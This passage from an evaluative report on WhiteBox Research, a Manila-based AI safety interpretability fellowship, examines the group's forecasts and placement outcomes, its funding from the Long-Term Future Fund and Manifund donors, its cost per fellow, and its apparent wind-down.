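| Fellows accepted into safety research at least half-time who would not have been without WhiteBox | At least 1: 75% | At least 2 more: 65% | 49% |
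| Fellows spending at least 10 hours a week on alignment study or interpretability projects | At least 4: 79% | At least 4 more: 89% | 70% |

WhiteBox therefore thought it would probably miss at least one of its two targets for open problems. But the 2024 figure implies fairly good odds for individual fellows. Six people were working on one problem each, and WhiteBox put the chance that at least four would succeed, as the target required, at 54%. If all six had the same chance and their results were independent, each had about a 60% chance of success.

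The 2025 target looks harder. WhiteBox hoped ten people would finish the second cohort's research phase. If all ten worked on the list, each would have needed about a 76% chance of success for the group to have a 55% chance of solving eight problems. Members of the first cohort could have helped, but WhiteBox also expected some fellows to choose other projects.

WhiteBox lowered its career goal over time. It originally aimed to produce three capable researchers. By April 2024, it wanted one fellow to enter a full-time research fellowship such as MATS. A few months later, it also counted half-time places and less selective programmes such as Apart Lab and SPAR. WhiteBox acknowledged that MATS would be a better result but thought it might be difficult to achieve by the end of the year. The lower target was more realistic for people with so little experience.

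The goal for weekly hours was even easier to meet, because private study counted and the fellowship itself already required that many hours. WhiteBox expected its second cohort to be in training at the end of 2024. The goal as worded didn't rule them out, so unless WhiteBox excluded them anyway, those fellows alone could have met the target. A count of former fellows still working six months after finishing would have been more informative.

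All the forecasts also assumed that WhiteBox would receive full funding for its second cohort. It received enough for the smaller of its two budgets, which may or may not count as full funding. This makes little difference to the September 2024 goal, because the first cohort's research ended before the new money arrived.

### From invitations to placements

WhiteBox originally put the chance of one qualifying acceptance in 2024 at 52%. It raised this to 75% in July after Apart invited all five fellows who had won prizes to join Apart Lab, probably in October or November. The remaining 25% was a sensible allowance for setbacks, such as a student declining the invitation, or accepting it but working only a few hours a week.

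Apart's invitations are also weaker evidence than placements because Apart was responding to a few days of teamwork, in one case by a team that included a WhiteBox staff member. During a research post of several months, a supervisor sees how the fellow works alone and copes with failed experiments. The fellow has also chosen to give up time that could have gone to a degree or a better-paid job.

Much of the outside recognition also came from a single source, Apart, which ran both public hackathons, issued the five invitations and took the two interns. Its approval is some evidence of quality, since it sees many newcomers from around the world, but one acceptance by an unrelated programme would have added more evidence than another Apart prize.

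WhiteBox's posts on Manifund do not name any fellow who later took up a place at Apart Lab or entered another programme. Later placements here exclude the two internships, which were part of the fellowship, and Reynoso's research fellowship at Pivotal Research, because he was on WhiteBox's staff.

As a result, none of the six main forecasts can be scored. The posts do not record how many problems the fellows solved by September 2024, how many entered research positions, how many kept studying, or how many of the ten completed the research phase, for which the target was seven. WhiteBox may still have met its goals. The linked retrospective was the natural place to report these results, and fellows may have published work or found jobs without mentioning WhiteBox.

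Even a full list of placements would not show how many WhiteBox had caused, because it had chosen olympiad medallists and other people with strong records, some of whom might have reached the same programmes without it. The 40 applicants it turned down would have made a useful comparison, especially those who narrowly missed a place. WhiteBox could have asked them through its Discord server a year later what they were doing.

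## Who paid for WhiteBox, what it cost and what became of it

WhiteBox's known income was about $169,000. More than nine tenths of it came from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), and donors on Manifund gave the rest. The LTFF supported work on risks from advanced AI and other long-term risks, and was part of EA Funds, a group of charitable funds tied to effective altruism.

### The grants in date order

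WhiteBox measured its staffing in full-time equivalents (FTE), so two people working half-time count as one.

| When | What WhiteBox asked for | Who paid | What the money covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $73,460 for 1.9 FTE over nine months, or at least $34,700 for 1.8 FTE over six | Manifund donors: $12,420 | Salaries ($8,837) and the first cohort's running costs until late March 2024 ($3,583) |
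| November 2023 | The same nine-month budget | LTFF: $61,460 | The pilot programme |
| Probably 2024 | Unknown | LTFF: amount unknown | Remaining costs of the first cohort |
| Mid-2024 | $136,240 for 3.75 FTE over nine months, or $86,400 for 2.75 FTE over eight | Manifund donors: $2,005 | Part of the staff's pay for September 2024 |
| September 2024 | The same two budgets | LTFF: $93,200 | The second cohort, at the lower budget |

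Renan Araujo gave $12,000 of the first $12,420, and four small donations made up the other $420. His grant left WhiteBox $61,460 short of its preferred budget, and the Long-Term Future Fund then awarded exactly that amount. The fund's published list of grants confirms the amount and the purpose. It dates the award to December 2023, whereas Tan wrote that approval came in November, so the fund probably recorded a later step.

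WhiteBox said in its 2024 proposal that it had raised $72,490 in late 2023. This is $1,390 less than the two awards combined, and WhiteBox did not explain the difference. Tan later wrote that two LTFF grants had paid for the rest of the first cohort, but the fund's list, which runs to April 2024, has only one in his name. The other was probably a later top-up. In spring 2024 WhiteBox was trying to raise another $5,100 for first-cohort costs such as stipends for mentors and fellows.

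Tan gave the figure of $93,200 for the second cohort, which is $6,800 more than the lower budget. He did not say what the extra money was for. An online grant aggregator lists about $86,000, close to the lower budget.

### Araujo's reasons for the first grant

Araujo was a regrantor, someone Manifund gives a budget to award at their discretion. Before deciding, he spoke to Tan and later to the whole team. He thought they were junior but organised, with complementary skills. He was confident mainly because of Tan, whose earlier work in effective altruism he had appreciated. He knew less about Urzo and Tahimic, and worried that three people without a strong track record might not manage to run an organisation.

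Gaurav Yadav had a similar impression of Tan. He doubted much of the plan and committed no money, but he expected the team to carry it out if someone else paid. That expectation proved correct, since WhiteBox completed its first cohort even though one founder left partway through.

The grant was too small to pay for the programme alone. Araujo hoped others would add at least $23,000, enough to bring WhiteBox to its minimum budget. He liked that the team had set measurable goals and planned for its fellows to move on to established programmes.

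He argued mainly that the programme was valuable as an experiment outside the field's hubs. He worried that the money might achieve more near those hubs, but noted that this objection applies to any such project, and made the grant without claiming to have answered it.

The program's value as an experiment is a good reason to grant it $12,000, about a sixth of the budget, but a weaker reason to fund further rounds unless the first one shows whether the approach works. The first cohort settled some practical questions, such as whether a small team in Manila could find able applicants and keep most of them for several months. But a funder would need placement results to compare Manila with the hubs, and WhiteBox Research's updates don't include them. Araujo or the LTFF could have required a follow-up survey as a condition of funding, at very little cost.

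### Why the LTFF's support mattered

WhiteBox applied to the LTFF at a bad time. The fund's report on the period, *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), says that its standard for grants peaked around September 2023, when the fund was short of cash. The fund accepted 19.3% of all applications over those 11 months. WhiteBox received considerably more than the average grant of about $38,000.

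This suggests that Araujo was not the only one who found the proposal persuasive. But the fund did not publish its reasons for the grant, so it is unclear whether its managers cared most about the region, the subject or the team. They had funded work outside the hubs before, giving Benjamin Sturgeon $12,000 in June 2023 for four months of research and community building in South Africa.

In the same report, Zhang and colleagues wrote that the LTFF had raised its standard for mechanistic interpretability grants because other funders and employers were paying more attention to the field. They described the change as mild to moderate and remained broadly optimistic about the research. Still, the change supports Yadav's suspicion in 2023 that the field was becoming saturated. The LTFF funded WhiteBox again that September, but WhiteBox taught only interpretability and depended heavily on a funder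 that was becoming more selective about it.

### What each place cost

The two 2023 awards totaled $73,880. That is about $5,700 for each of the 13 people WhiteBox accepted, or about $7,400 for each of the ten who entered the research phase.

These figures exclude the second LTFF grant for the first cohort. If that grant was for the $5,100 WhiteBox was seeking, the figures rise to about $6,100 and $7,900. They may also exclude some unpaid work, because the Manifund grant paid the founders only from about December 2023 and they had been preparing the programme since at least September.

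Besides training 13 people, the money paid for the founders' own study and for other work towards an AI safety community in the region, which was to take 10% of their time. The founders also had to design a curriculum and a selection process from scratch, which they could reuse for a second cohort.

The second cohort was nevertheless set to cost more. The LTFF grant, by Tan's figure, and the small donations add up to $95,205, or about $9,500 for each of the ten people WhiteBox hoped would complete the research phase. The number who did is unknown. Most of the increase came from a larger team, not from higher pay. Both the 2023 budget and the lower 2024 budget work out at roughly $4,000 a month for each full-time worker, including all the programme's other costs.

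Cost per person makes a part-time fellowship look cheaper than it is, because each fellow receives so little training. If all the fellows in the first cohort worked the 10 to 15 hours a week that WhiteBox asked for, they put in 2,700 to 4,100 hours in total, and each hour cost the funders $18 to $27.

The cost of each additional researcher would be a more useful figure, but calculating it requires the missing placement results. For comparison, the LTFF also awarded Nathaniel Monson $70,000 in August 2023, nearly the cost of WhiteBox's first cohort, to spend six months moving into alignment research. The goals included solving one of Neel Nanda's 200 problems.

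The comparison is rough, because Monson had a professor advising him and also planned to develop a proposal for a research paper. But if two WhiteBox fellows became researchers who would not have done so otherwise, the programme would look cheap compared with a grant of that kind. Its low cost per place would matter little to its funders if none did.

### Raising money between cohorts

WhiteBox had to look for its next grant before it had finished training its first fellows. In April 2024 its money was due to run out in July or August, and Tan named fundraising as one of the team's three main goals until then. It was seeking $92,300 to last until March 2025, nearly all for the second cohort. By July it had increased its preferred request to $136,240, which would have paid for a larger team and two more months.

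Few funders were interested. Meta Charity Funders, a network of donors, rejected WhiteBox's application. WhiteBox also applied through the Nonlinear Network, which shows AI safety projects to several funders at once, but heard from none of them. It was considering applying to Open Philanthropy, a much larger grantmaker, but otherwise it was waiting for the LTFF.

Two weeks before the first cohort ended, Tan wrote that WhiteBox still had no funding for the second and expected the LTFF's decision within two weeks. Fourteen donations on Manifund, ranging from $10 to $575, had raised just over 2% of the lower budget. That money helped pay the staff in September while they evaluated the first cohort and prepared for the next.

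The uncertainty made it hard to plan. Kyle Reynoso's contract ran only until August, and WhiteBox could extend it only with more money. By July, WhiteBox had also leased an office until May 2025, about nine months after its funding was due to end. If the LTFF had refused, WhiteBox would have considered continuing on a smaller scale, but it would still have had to deal with the lease.

The new grant solved this problem for only a few months. The lower budget ran until April 2025, and WhiteBox expected the second cohort to finish in March. This left about a month to evaluate the fellowship, help fellows apply elsewhere and raise money for a third round in June.

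It would also have been too early to judge the results. WhiteBox's targets for further placements ran until the end of May, and a fellow might need much longer to find a research post, so a funder would have had to decide on the third round with little evidence from the second. A grant to pay one person part-time for six months after the teaching ended would have eased this problem for a small fraction of the cost of another cohort.

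### After the second cohort

WhiteBox has probably stopped operating, but the evidence is indirect. Tan now works at 80,000 Hours, a careers advice nonprofit, where he helps organisations find candidates for work on making AI go well. He describes WhiteBox's aims in the past tense. On its page for a talk by Reynoso, AI Safety Diliman described him as WhiteBox's former Learning Director and a former interpretability fellow at Pivotal Research. At least two of the three people on the team in mid-2024 have therefore left.

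Tan did not announce a closure in his final reports on Manifund. He apologised for the delay in "closing this project", but he meant the paperwork for each grant. Around the same time, he recommended that funders support Apart Research and mentioned "our fellows at WhiteBox Research", as if the organisation were still active. It is therefore unclear when WhiteBox stopped, if it did, or why. It may have run out of money, or its staff may have left for other work.

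WhiteBox Research's donation page still describes the organization in the present tense. This is weak evidence that it is still running, because such a page can stay online after the work has ended. According to the page, WhiteBox is a project of Players Philanthropy Fund, a Texas charity that serves as its legal host and lets American donors deduct their gifts from tax.

This kind of hosting spares a small group the cost of setting up its own charity. It also makes the group harder for outsiders to follow, because a hosted project usually does not file its own American tax return and can end without a formal dissolution. That may be why Tan's reports are the main public account of how WhiteBox spent its money.

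The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) has closed too. The fund's *Closing the LTFF* explains that its managers were stepping back from the work and that donors had trusted them personally to use the money well. EA Funds replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which supports similar early-stage projects. The new fund launched in August 2026, according to Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds*. That was more than a year after WhiteBox's last known budget was due to run out, so the LTFF's closure is unlikely to explain what happened to WhiteBox.

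Some of the same people are involved in AI Safety Diliman. Its president, Lexley Villasis, won the hackathon on AI and democracy with Reynoso and the WhiteBox fellow Ivan Enclonar. She had also been outreach director of Condor Global SEA, a camp in Singapore that, like WhiteBox, tried to train talented Southeast Asians in AI safety. Twenty-five people attended the introductory talk she and Reynoso gave with Danielle Castillo, an independent researcher who has lobbied for AI governance in the Philippine Congress.

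AI Safety Diliman differs from WhiteBox in its work on governance and does not present itself as WhiteBox's successor. Kairos, a nonprofit that helps build the AI safety field, supports the group, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative is its legal host, much as Players Philanthropy Fund is for WhiteBox. According to the Manila Bulletin, one project at AI Safety Diliman's 2026 demo day tested how language models respond to questions about the impeachment of Sara Duterte, and whether their answers change with the wording and language of the prompt.
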